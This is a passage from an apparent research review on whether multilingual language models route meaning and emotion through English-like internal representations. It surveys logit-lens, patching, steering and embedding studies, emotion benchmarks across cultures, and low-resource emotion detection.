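| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary. An entropy of 14 bits is like an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, and 1 to 2 bits is like one among two to four. The gap-filling task gave a similar pattern. In the repetition task, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English, while in the other languages English still rose first. The researchers suspect tokenisation explains this difference. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones.

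Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of an activation lies in directions that affect the choice of the next token. On a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%, activations stayed at about 20% for most of the network and rose to 30% in the last ten layers. The lens therefore misses most of what the middle layers hold. For this reason, they think Llama-2 works with concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages, and they don't conclude that it translates into English internally.

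The experiment is strong evidence that English words can be read from Llama-2's middle layers. It is weaker evidence that English has shaped the concepts themselves, because the output matrix could produce the same readings if it linked concepts most strongly to English words.

### Do other methods find as much English?

The amount of English found depends on the method used to read the activations. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three methods on the same activations. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, adds a small trained correction at each layer so that the activation better predicts the model's final output. The third, a Gaussian mixture model, treats each language's activations as a cloud of points and estimates which cloud a new activation belongs to.

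On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens found substantially more English than the tuned lens or the mixture model did. All three methods have weaknesses. The tuned lens may erase real traces of English because its training pushes every layer towards the final non-English word, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The mixture model learns its clouds from text in each language, so it may mostly detect the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true internal language of an activation, so their comparison can't show which method is right.

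Results from OLMo-2, one of the models studied, fit the idea that some of the English bias comes from the output matrix. The model was trained mainly on English. Its activations form clearly separate clusters for each language through nearly all layers, yet the words decoded from them still lean towards English.

The result depends on the model as well as the method. In translation tasks without English as source or target, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Instruction tuning, which often uses less multilingual data, hardly changed the amount of English.

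### Which words appear in English first

Single-word translation is an artificial task, so in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They counted a word as routed through English if the logit lens showed its English equivalent in the model's layers.

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, and the lens showed English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". More generally, the models often routed nouns and verbs through English, while Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 rarely did so with prepositions, determiners and conjunctions.

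The test may partly explain the contrast. "Soleil" has a clear English equivalent, but "du" means "of the" or "some", and the choice between "le" and "la" depends on French grammatical gender. English equivalents of such words are harder to find even if the model processes the sentence in an English-like way.

Routing also varied between models. The following shares are for Mandarin, which has the advantage that its words are never spelled like English ones:

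| Model | Languages listed for training | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The share falls as the number of training languages rises, as one would expect if training data determine how English-like the processing is. But the four models differ in many other ways. Schut and colleagues note that the number of languages doesn't explain why Mixtral routes more words through English than Llama does in French (63% against 57%) and German (71% against 58%), since both models had plenty of text in these languages. They suggest that smaller models route more words through English, but this explanation is doubtful for Mixtral, which has more parameters than Llama in total but uses fewer for each token.

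A comparison with another language would make these shares easier to interpret. The lens reads dozens of layers, so some related words will appear by chance. The case for a special role of English would be much weaker if German equivalents of Mandarin words appeared half as often as English ones than if they almost never appeared.

### Do English steering vectors work better than native ones?

Schut and colleagues also tested whether English vectors can change what the models write in other languages. They chose 72 target words and wrote ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in every language. They used the sentences to make a topic vector, such as one for "animal", and combined it with a vector for the desired output language. They counted a success when the continuation was coherent and contained the target word.

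English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would work about equally well in a universal space, so the result supports a space centred on English.

That is a reasonable reading, but English vectors may also work better because the model handles English text more precisely. To help separate these explanations, researchers could reduce the number of English sentences until the English and native vectors were equally reliable.

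English doesn't always have an advantage either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with figures of speech, English vectors were among the weakest sources in three of four models. In the semantic hub study, English and native sentiment vectors had similarly small effects. Topic words may depend on English more than tone or style does, but the studies also used different models and measures of success.

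### Patching a concept from one language into another

The logit lens only reads activations, whereas in activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used patching to test whether Llama-2-7B stores a concept separately from the language expressing it.

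They ran one prompt that asked for the German word for "book" in Italian and another that asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 16–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) |

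A patch between layers 12 and 16 changes the language but not the concept. At this token, the model therefore has information about the output language before it has the concept.

This could still happen if every language had its own version of each concept. To test that possibility, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts with five different input languages and put the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. Let $z_C$ be the shared part of concept $C$ and $z_{L}$ the part specific to language $L$. If the two parts simply add up, the average over $k$ languages is

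$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{L}(z_C + z_L) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{L} z_L$$

Averaging representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs the language-specific parts together. It raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. If concepts and languages were entangled, the average would be a confusing mixture and translation should get worse. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so the gain seems to come from combining languages. The researchers found the same pattern in several other models, including Aya-23-8B.

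Chinese was among the five input languages, so the average included an activation for the word that the model had to produce, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers avoided this problem in a further experiment by putting averages from non-English prompts into a prompt that asked for an English definition. Llama-2 wrote definitions about as good as those it gave for ordinary words, or better.

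These results are good evidence that languages share representations of simple concepts and that the model uses these representations. They don't show that the representations are neutral between languages, because averaging would work just as well if the model converted German, Dutch and Russian words into an English-centred representation before the point of the patch.

*Language Defaults Before Content* reports patching results that give English a more prominent role. The experiments copied activations from a model's good translations into its bad translations of the same sentence. In Gemma-3-4B, when the good translation was into English, a patch around layer 16 of 34 switched most outputs to English. An activation from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. Information about the specific sentence began to transfer one layer later. Switching between closely related languages, such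 as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, happened only around layer 24 and in at most 12% of cases.

The researchers call this early signal a default to English. But the copied activation comes from a prompt that asks for English, so the switch doesn't show that a translation from French into Chinese passes through English. The switch also came early for other well-resourced languages in Latin script, so the result may reflect how easily the model writes in a language rather than a special role for English.

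### Varying the amount of English in training

Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in 2025, tracks how features in a model influence later features and the output. Anthropic's researchers used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and for opposites that are shared across the three languages, and language-specific features that help produce the final word. They also found signs that English is the model's default output language.

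One can't tell from a finished model whether its shared features depend on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models with different amounts of English in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. They trained another model on only those four languages.

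They broke each model's computations into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. If $p_L(f)$ is the share of the texts activating feature $f$ that are in language $L$, the feature's multilingual score is

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_L p_L(f)\log p_L(f)$$

A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in two of the five languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

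The average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern was the same whether English made up 20% or 90% of the text. It also appeared in the model without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can form a shared space in its middle layers without English.

English still influenced what the languages shared. The overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. However, the other languages' features overlapped more with each other, at 89%, which doesn't fit a simple picture with English at the centre.

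The score doesn't measure whether a feature has the same meaning in every language. A feature that responds to commas would score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues partly address this by tracing individual sentences, where they found groups of middle-layer features that link words with similar meanings across languages. The models are also very small by current standards, although the researchers saw the same rise and fall in Llama-3.2-1B.

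### Models trained on more Japanese

Larger models trained on a lot of Japanese text also show that English in the middle layers is not inevitable. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) applied the logit lens to three models while they repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. Llama, trained mostly on English, showed English words in its middle layers. Swallow, which had extra training in Japanese, showed a noticeable amount of Japanese there. English was almost absent from the middle layers of LLM-jp, which was trained on both languages.

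Later comparisons support this. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Qwen-3 shifts to English tokens at earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tested models' written reasoning on maths problems in eleven languages. A version of LLM-jp averaged 49.2% when it reasoned in Japanese and 43.7% in English, while a version of Swallow based on Llama 3.1 did better in English (58.6%, compared with 53.0% in Japanese). The best intermediate language for written reasoning also seems to depend on the training data, although written reasoning isn't the same as activations.

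Similarity to English is, on its own, weaker evidence that processing passes through an English-like space. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that activations for high-resource languages are more similar to those for English, and interprets this as convergence on an English-centred way of reasoning. The result would fit a language-neutral space equally well if activations for French and Chinese were as similar to each other as they are to those for English.

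### Neurons that move activations into the shared space

If a model has to move other languages into a shared space to process them, preventing this should make its answers worse. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, tested this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They looked in the first 20 layers for what they call transfer neurons, which move activations towards the shared space.

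For each language, they took the average activation over English sentences and their translations as the centre $C$ of the shared space. Let $h_k$ be the activation for sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward block, and $\alpha_{i,k} v_i$ what neuron $i$ adds to it. The neuron's score is the average increase in similarity to the centre:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(h_k + \alpha_{i,k} v_i,\, C) - \cos(h_k,\, C)\Big]$$

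They then switched off the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 0.2% of the total, while the model answered factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on questions that it had originally answered fairly well (F1 measures how well an answer's words match those of the correct answer):

| Language | F1 before | Change without transfer neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
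| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The transfer neurons clearly matter for answering questions. However, Tezuka and Inoue assumed that the shared space is centred on English and used English sentences to define its centre, so their experiment can't test whether the space is English.

The differences between languages are also hard to reconcile with a conversion into English. Dutch and Italian activations start close to the English ones, so these languages should need the least conversion, yet switching off their neurons did the most damage. Japanese and Korean activations start further away, and the damage was much smaller. The neurons for Dutch and Italian are largely the same, with a Jaccard index of 0.75, so they may do something necessary in many languages. Asking the same questions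 in English with these neurons switched off would show whether the damage is specific to other languages.

### Do models need English?

The experiments support the three claims about English to different degrees:

| Claim | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English words are readable midway | Strong in English-dominated models, weaker in more multilingual ones | Logit lens results in Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 |
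| English shapes the shared space | Moderate, and dependent on training data | Feature overlap that grows with the share of English, and topic vectors that work best when made from English |
| The model needs English as an intermediate step | Not shown | A shared space also forms without English, and LLM-jp shows almost no English when it processes Japanese |

Evidence from models that never saw English can't rule out that a model trained mostly on English depends on it. To test this, researchers could remove whatever distinguishes English from other languages in such a model's middle layers, then check whether the model can still translate French into Chinese. They could do the same for German as a control. If only the English removal damaged the translation, that would be evidence that the model needs English.

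The closest intervention so far concerns translations that models write out. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied AI agents that could translate a task into English before acting on it. When the researchers removed the translation tool and matched the results for length, the agents behaved less consistently across languages, and the effect was larger in models that had used the tool more. Writing out an English translation therefore helps some agents behave consistently, but the experiment didn't test whether their activations pass through an English-like space.

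### From word meanings to emotions

None of these studies reports separate results for emotional writing in its main text. Wendler and colleagues mention the emotional associations of words only as a topic for future work. Schut and colleagues include "good" and "bad" among their target words, but their published results combine all topics. Dumas and colleagues studied simple concepts and note that they left out words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. The idea that models represent anger or joy in an English-like space is therefore inferred from how they process other words.

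The inference could fail because the logit lens shows likely next words, while an angry tone can run through a whole paragraph. In the middle of a Spanish complaint, the next word may well be "de" (of), and the lens might show nothing about anger. Emotion words also translate less exactly than words like "flower" or "book".

A better test would apply the unembedding matrix to an emotion vector instead of to the activation for a single token. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with vectors from English stories, and one vector promoted the character 震. Researchers could make an anger vector from Hindi stories and subtract the Hindi average over all emotions. If the vector promoted "angry" more than Hindi words for anger, that would extend the finding about readable English words to emotions. They would need to allow for tokenisation, because a Hindi word split into several tokens is harder to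 detect than an English word that is a single token.

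## Emotion words and the pull towards English meanings

If a multilingual model represents emotions in an English-like way, its representation of the Japanese word for pride may shift towards the meaning of the English word. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, looked for such shifts in word representations and in generated answers. They concluded that multilingual models anchor emotions to English and mostly reflect Western norms. The models they tested are now obsolete, but their main argument still matters: aligning two languages can be a mistake if their speakers don't mean the same thing. They found that emotion words became more alike across languages in a multilingual model, but whether that is an error depends on how similar the meanings are for human speakers.

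### Distances between 271 emotion words

The researchers compared four encoders, one each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, with XLM-R base, the multilingual model behind Singh and colleagues' emotion classifier. Encoders turn a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) but don't generate text. The researchers put 271 English emotion words into the phrases "I feel …" and "I am …", machine-translated the phrases, and averaged the two embeddings for each emotion.

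Because separately trained encoders don't share coordinates, Havaldar and colleagues compared how far joy is from every other emotion in each model. If $a_w$ is the embedding of emotion $w$ in one model and $b_w$ its embedding in another, their similarity is the correlation between two lists of distances:

$$\text{sim}(w) = \text{corr}_{u\neq w}\big(\|a_w-a_u\|,\; \|b_w-b_u\|\big)$$

They illustrate this with four distances:

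| Distance from joy to | Monolingual English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13.05 | 28.44 |
| Elation | 9.85 | 6.68 |
| Sadness | 12.55 | 28.48 |
| Happiness | 2.23 | 4.25 |

The correlation is 0.83, because both models put joy far from anger and sadness and close to happiness. The same measure can compare a word with its translation. These are the averages over all 271 emotions:

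| Language | Own encoder compared with XLM-R | English compared with this language, separate encoders | English compared with this language, within XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.758 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.318 | 0.222 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.378 | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Japanese | 0.332 | 0.055 | 0.485 |

Only English has its emotions arranged in much the same way in both models. Within XLM-R, each other language's arrangement is also closer to that of English than to the one in its own monolingual encoder. The researchers attribute this to training on text such as Wikipedia, which covers the same topics in many languages.

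They also tested an encoder trained to give an English sentence and its translation the same embedding. This explicit alignment also changed the arrangement of emotions least in English. The similarity to XLM-R's arrangement was 0.483 for English, 0.332 for Japanese, 0.280 for Spanish and 0.102 for Chinese.

### Is the shared arrangement English?

A correlation between English and Spanish is the same in both directions, so the stability of English is the main evidence that the other languages moved towards it. But English may look stable because its encoder and XLM-R came from the same laboratory and use similar training methods, while other groups built the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese encoders. Two Japanese encoders from different groups might also have a similarity of only 0.33. The researchers acknowledge that the encoders' training data differ, but they provide no such comparison.

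The figures for separate encoders are also poor estimates of how much two languages differ, because their sign can depend on the choice of distance measure. When Havaldar and colleagues used cosine distance instead of ordinary distance, the similarity between English and Spanish changed from 0.222 to −0.219, and between English and Chinese from 0.213 to −0.223. The values within XLM-R hardly changed.

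Like several earlier experiments, this one includes no language pair without English, such as Spanish and Chinese, so the result could also fit a language-neutral space.

The word list also favours English distinctions. The 271 English emotions became 247 different Spanish phrases, 246 Japanese ones and only 210 Chinese ones. Some distinctions between English words were therefore lost before the Chinese encoder processed any text. A Japanese emotion with no English name could not be on the list.

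### Pride and shame

Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, while shame is more acceptable in Japan. Havaldar and colleagues checked whether models reflect this difference. They drew valence and arousal axes through the embeddings, using the average of five emotions for each end of each axis. Pride was slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and shame slightly more unpleasant, as expected. But pride was not higher in arousal in English, and the researchers call the overall result inconclusive.

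They then gave GPT-3 six situations involving public praise and measured the probability of the continuations "proud", "happy", "ashamed" and "embarrassed". The expected difference did not appear consistently. For instance, after an award in front of coworkers, "I feel proud" was more likely in Japanese (log probability −14.2) than in English (−17.8).

Such comparisons between languages are unreliable because a sentence's log probability depends on how many tokens it has. Comparing words within each language reduces this problem, although word length still matters. In all six situations, "embarrassed" was less probable relative to "proud" in Japanese than in English, the opposite of what the researchers expected. "Ashamed" showed the same pattern in three of the six situations and the expected one in the other three.

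In a small user study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 19 questions about situations that people in different cultures react to differently, such as guests keeping their shoes on. The prompts set the cultural context either with an English sentence such as "You live in Japan" or by being in Japanese. Two volunteers per language rated from 1 to 7 how well each answer fitted what a native speaker would say. For Chinese and Japanese, answers to native-language prompts scored lower than answers to English prompts.

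Translation may explain some of this. When Havaldar and colleagues asked in English how someone living in Japan would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 answered "nervous and anxious". When asked in Japanese, it answered that this would be fun and would deepen the friendship. But the Japanese prompt uses 対決する, which often means to face off in a contest. The cheerful answer makes sense if GPT-4 took the question to be about a match or a video game. The volunteers also gave one rating for language and culture together, so unnatural Japanese could lower the score of a culturally suitable answer.

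### How much do people's emotion meanings differ?

In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) compared emotion meanings in 2,474 spoken languages using colexification, where a language has one word for several related concepts. If many languages in a family use the same word for anger and envy, for example, those concepts are strongly linked in that family's network. The networks varied significantly between language families, and geographic proximity predicted which families were similar. But all families distinguished emotions mainly by valence and physiological activation, which is close to arousal. *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* reports that other cross-cultural work found these two dimensions, along with power and novelty, in every language studied.

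People can organise emotions by the same dimensions without agreeing on how pleasant or intense a particular experience is. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared the feelings that participants reported in English and Japanese surveys. Specific emotions were more stable across the two cultures than valence and arousal were. After adjustment for variation within each culture, the correlation between the English and Japanese reports exceeded 0.9 for many specific emotions, including fear, sadness and amusement, but was only 0.74 for valence and about zero (−0.065) for arousal.

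Word use in human writing suggests that valence is largely shared across languages. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, used human ratings to find directions for valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) in English, Polish and French word vectors. The 95% intervals for the cosine between the English and Polish directions were 0.87 to 0.89 for valence, 0.79 to 0.82 for arousal and 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance. The French directions were less similar to both, and valence had little advantage over arousal. However, the French directions came from about 1,000 words, compared with about 13,500 for English, and fewer words make directions noisier, which lowers the cosines.

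Some of this agreement arises because the word vectors had already been aligned using translation pairs. Sikora and colleagues still found interpretable differences. The Polish arousal direction was closer than the English one to words about killing and hospital stays, while the English direction was closer to words about sightseeing and bright colours. They warn that several of the word groups they found reflect peculiarities of the text collections.

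These figures are not directly comparable with Havaldar and colleagues' similarities, but they make it hard to believe that English and Japanese emotion words are as unrelated as a value of 0.055 implies. Some of the increase to 0.485 in XLM-R may therefore be a correction for weaknesses in the separate encoders.

### When alignment is a fault

The argument against strong alignment applies beyond those encoders. Machine translation turns "I feel frustrated" into a Chinese sentence with 沮丧, which is closer to "dejected". Havaldar and colleagues point out that a Chinese speaker might choose a different phrase where an English speaker would say "frustrated". A model that gives both sentences the same representation can't preserve the difference. In the mixed case from the first section, alignment shrinks the language-specific remainder, which is useful if the remainder is noise but harmful if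 it is part of the word's meaning.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured a similar trade-off for factual and cultural knowledge. Some questions should have the same answer in every language, but others, such as which number to call in an emergency, should not. They applied four alignment methods to Gemma 12B and tested it in six languages other than English. Three methods trained the model further, and the fourth added a vector that pushes its activations towards English.

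All four methods improved average accuracy on general academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but reduced it on culture-specific ones, by up to 3.4 points. The English vector involves no training, so forgetting during training can't explain the drop it caused.

Han and colleagues also found that steering the middle layers improved general knowledge most, while steering deeper layers improved cultural knowledge most. Using a separate vector at each depth reduced the trade-off between the two but didn't eliminate it. They didn't study emotion, and the effects are small. If emotions behave similarly, a model could represent anger similarly across languages in its middle layers and still distinguish between the languages in later ones. Comparing languages at only one layer might then miss cultural differences that affect the model's answer.

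### The case for a common core

One can also argue that a good multilingual model should have a shared valence representation. If speakers everywhere distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions, a model that learned this distinction separately for each language would waste data and do badly in languages with little text. On this view, it is good that an English valence vector steers Estonian text, and that features learned with English word ratings help predict Chinese ratings, as Wu and colleagues found.

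This defence works better for valence than for finer distinctions. Pride can be pleasant in both the United States and Japan, but people in the two countries may differ in when they feel it and whether they show it. A model could represent the English and Japanese words for pride as pleasant and still give poor advice about accepting praise in a Japanese office.

High similarity alone therefore can't show whether a model is wrong. A more informative test would check whether the model's differences between languages match those between people. Native speakers of English and Japanese could rate how similar pairs of emotion words are in their own language, including words that have no translation. If the model's representations differ on the same pairs as the two groups' ratings, the model has kept the relevant differences. Havaldar and colleagues' test of pride and shame works this way, but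 it covers only those two emotions.

### Korean and English words without a translation

No one appears to have repeated the 271-word comparison on a current language model, so the claim that multilingual models anchor emotion words to English still rests on results from old encoders. The nearest recent counterpart, *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026), examines whether models trained on Korean and English represent an emotion word differently if the other language has no single word for it.

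The researchers had 19 such gap words in Korean and 27 in English, along with more than 200 words per language that do have a translation. They put each word into the sentence "I am …" or its Korean equivalent and found the most similar word in the other language. Their similarity score is

$$\text{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

Here $r$ is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Subtracting $r$ prevents a word from scoring highly just because it is close to many words.

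Gap words tended to have weaker matches than other words in 94% of the embedding spaces for Korean and 97% of those for English. These percentages overstate the evidence, because the 4,000 spaces per language are variations on ten combinations of model and embedding type, all tested with the same few gap words. A classifier that combined the scores is more informative. It ranked a gap word above an ordinary word 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English, compared with 50% for guessing.

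Jung and colleagues' results are evidence that some language-specific meaning survives when a model learns two languages together. But gap words could also match poorly because they are rare and the models represent rare words less well. The result also may not carry over to a model trained on dozens of languages and mostly English text, since the researchers chose models trained only on Korean and English.

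### Prompting newer models in the local language

More recent work supports the finding about generated answers, at least for models released up to 2025. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions about how one would feel in a given situation and asked people in six countries to choose among six labels. Depending on the pair of countries, the majority answers matched on 29% to 55% of the questions. Models often failed to infer the country from the prompt's language. Adding "You live in India" to Hindi prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but naming Mexico in Spanish prompts raised it by only one.

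Models do better with English prompts partly because they have a weak command of some other languages. With the country named, GPT-4 answered 54% of the Ethiopian questions correctly in English but only 29% in Amharic. But Gemini 1.5 Flash did at least as well in the local language as in English for all five countries where Belay and colleagues compared the two languages.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects scenarios to which speakers of seven languages react differently. On scenarios with images, Gemma 3 27B predicted the Japanese reaction correctly 30% of the time with Japanese prompts, compared with 44% with English prompts and 39% with Arabic ones. The researchers suggest that the model may reason through English, which the logit lens could test more directly. But that wouldn't easily explain why Arabic prompts also did better than Japanese ones. Another possibility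 is that some of the 14 emotion labels have slightly different meanings in Japanese.

Dai and colleagues also report some evidence in favour of alignment, as the Aya models, which their developers optimised for multilingual use, had more consistent accuracy across languages than most others. But accuracy can also be consistent because a model does poorly in every language, and Aya-101 averaged only about 31% on text.

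English prompts don't guarantee accurate answers about American emotions either. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings with survey answers from the United States, Mexico and Chile. European Americans expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendly feelings. All six models showed the reverse when playing a European American. The models' ratings also correlated more with each other (0.72 on average) than with people's (0.47). Their answers may therefore reflect the friendly manner of a chatbot more than American norms.

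In the same study, switching the Mexican and Chilean prompts from Spanish to English improved all six models' agreement with the human results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues infer that the models know more about Latin American culture in English. However, the scores changed only on comparisons between cultures, not on comparisons between emotions within one culture. A model that simply gives lower ratings in Spanish would produce this pattern, because the American prompts were always in English.

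Training on more text from a culture may help, but not with everything. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) adapted 1,280 English dialogues to Korean culture and asked five models to identify the emotion. Average accuracy fell from 37% on the English dialogues to 33% on the Korean ones. EXAONE, a model trained on a large amount of Korean text, had the smallest drop (1.1 points), and GPT-4o judged EXAONE's replies to be more culturally appropriate. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate on the Korean dialogues, at 42% compared with EXAONE's 30%. Even with a description, the models recognised at most 17.7% of cases of two emotions without an English equivalent: *jeong* (a deep bond that grows through shared experience) and *han* (a mixture of suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing).

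## Decoding and steering in low-resource languages

In a language with little training text, a model may fail to recognise even plain anger or joy. Emotion-detection systems score much lower in Swahili and Yoruba than in English or Russian. A missing emotion representation is only one of several possible causes of a low score.

### Scores in 32 languages

The largest comparison is SemEval-2025 Task 11, a competition in 32 languages that Muhammad and colleagues organised and that had over 700 participants. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 of these languages.

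Fluent speakers marked every emotion they thought the writer might have felt, choosing from anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and rated the intensity of each from 0 to 3. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating exceeds 0.5. If two annotators rate an emotion 1 and the rest rate it 0, it counts as present with three annotators (average 0.67) but absent with five (average 0.4).

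In the main track, teams could train on labelled texts in the target language. In the cross-lingual track, they could train only on other languages. The table shows the best macro-F1 in each track, along with the score of Qwen2.5-72B when prompted with eight examples:

| Language | Source of texts | Main track | Cross-lingual track | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
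| Russian | Social media | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Tatar | Social media | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| English | Social media | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News and social media | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Yoruba | News | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | News and social media | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Emakhuwa | Translated from Mozambican Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Some of these differences come from the texts. Annotators wrote most of the Hindi sentences specifically to express emotion, and about 80% of the Hindi test texts have a single label. Yoruba news is probably harder to label than a sentence written to express anger.

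Training on the target language made little difference in well-resourced languages. For Hindi, German, English, Spanish and Chinese, the best cross-lingual score was at most 0.03 lower than the best score in the main track. The drop was 0.15 for Kinyarwanda, 0.11 for Amharic and 0.10 for Yoruba. Fewer teams entered the cross-lingual track, which may explain part of these drops.

Swahili is different because its score was about equally low in both tracks. If the main problem were poor transfer of emotion knowledge from other languages, training on 3,307 Swahili texts should have helped. The cause is more likely the models' weak command of Swahili or the quality of the labels.

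The cross-lingual results are also only indirect evidence about representations. The best system for most languages was a version of Gemma 2 trained further on emotion data from all the other languages, and this training may have created some of the alignment between languages that it relied on.

### The same texts in Portuguese and Emakhuwa

Emakhuwa, a Bantu language of Mozambique, has the lowest scores. Its texts are checked translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones and apparently keep the same labels, so comparing the two sets isolates the effect of language unusually well. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.40 on the Portuguese texts and 0.20 on the Emakhuwa ones.

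Qwen scored 0.52 on Brazilian Portuguese. The Mozambican texts or their labels therefore seem harder to begin with, so comparing Emakhuwa with Brazilian Portuguese would exaggerate the effect of the language. The translators may also have lost some emotional nuance, although native speakers of both languages would have to judge how much.

The best cross-lingual system for Emakhuwa could train on the Portuguese texts, which have the same topics and labelling style, but it scored only 0.21, slightly above the 0.16 from always giving the most common answer.

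### Newer results

More recently, *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5-mini and Gemma-3-27B on 11 of the competition's languages and found that Amharic and Hausa still scored lower than high-resource languages. Prompts based on psychological theories of emotion raised scores by 0.5% to 28.1%, depending on the model and language, so a model's score with one prompt is a poor measure of what the model represents.

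In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with further training in nine languages, including Tatar, Zulu and Emakhuwa. Their systems called the same model three times and combined the answers. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged macro-F1 scores of 41 to 47 out of 100. With adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights, they averaged 50 to 53.

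Shernazarov and colleagues argue that prompts can't supply language competence that a model lacks. But the adapters were trained on only 11,214 short texts from seven languages, far too few to teach a model Tatar or Emakhuwa. Much of the gain probably came from learning how the annotators assign labels, or from making better use of information the models already had.

### Steering with an English probe

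Few studies have steered emotion in low-resource languages. Laurent and colleagues found that their valence vectors worked least well in Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. Four other studies steer something other than emotion, but they help show what can go wrong.

*Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) studies syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), not emotion. Models often confuse valid arguments with believable ones, and the researchers tried to correct this using only English activations. They tested the result in seven high-resource languages (including English) and in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

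They trained a probe on English syllogisms to separate valid from invalid arguments, and averaged the activations for each class. For a new argument with activation $a$, the probe chooses a class $c$, and the simplest method moves the activation towards that class's average $C_c$:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(C_c - a)$$

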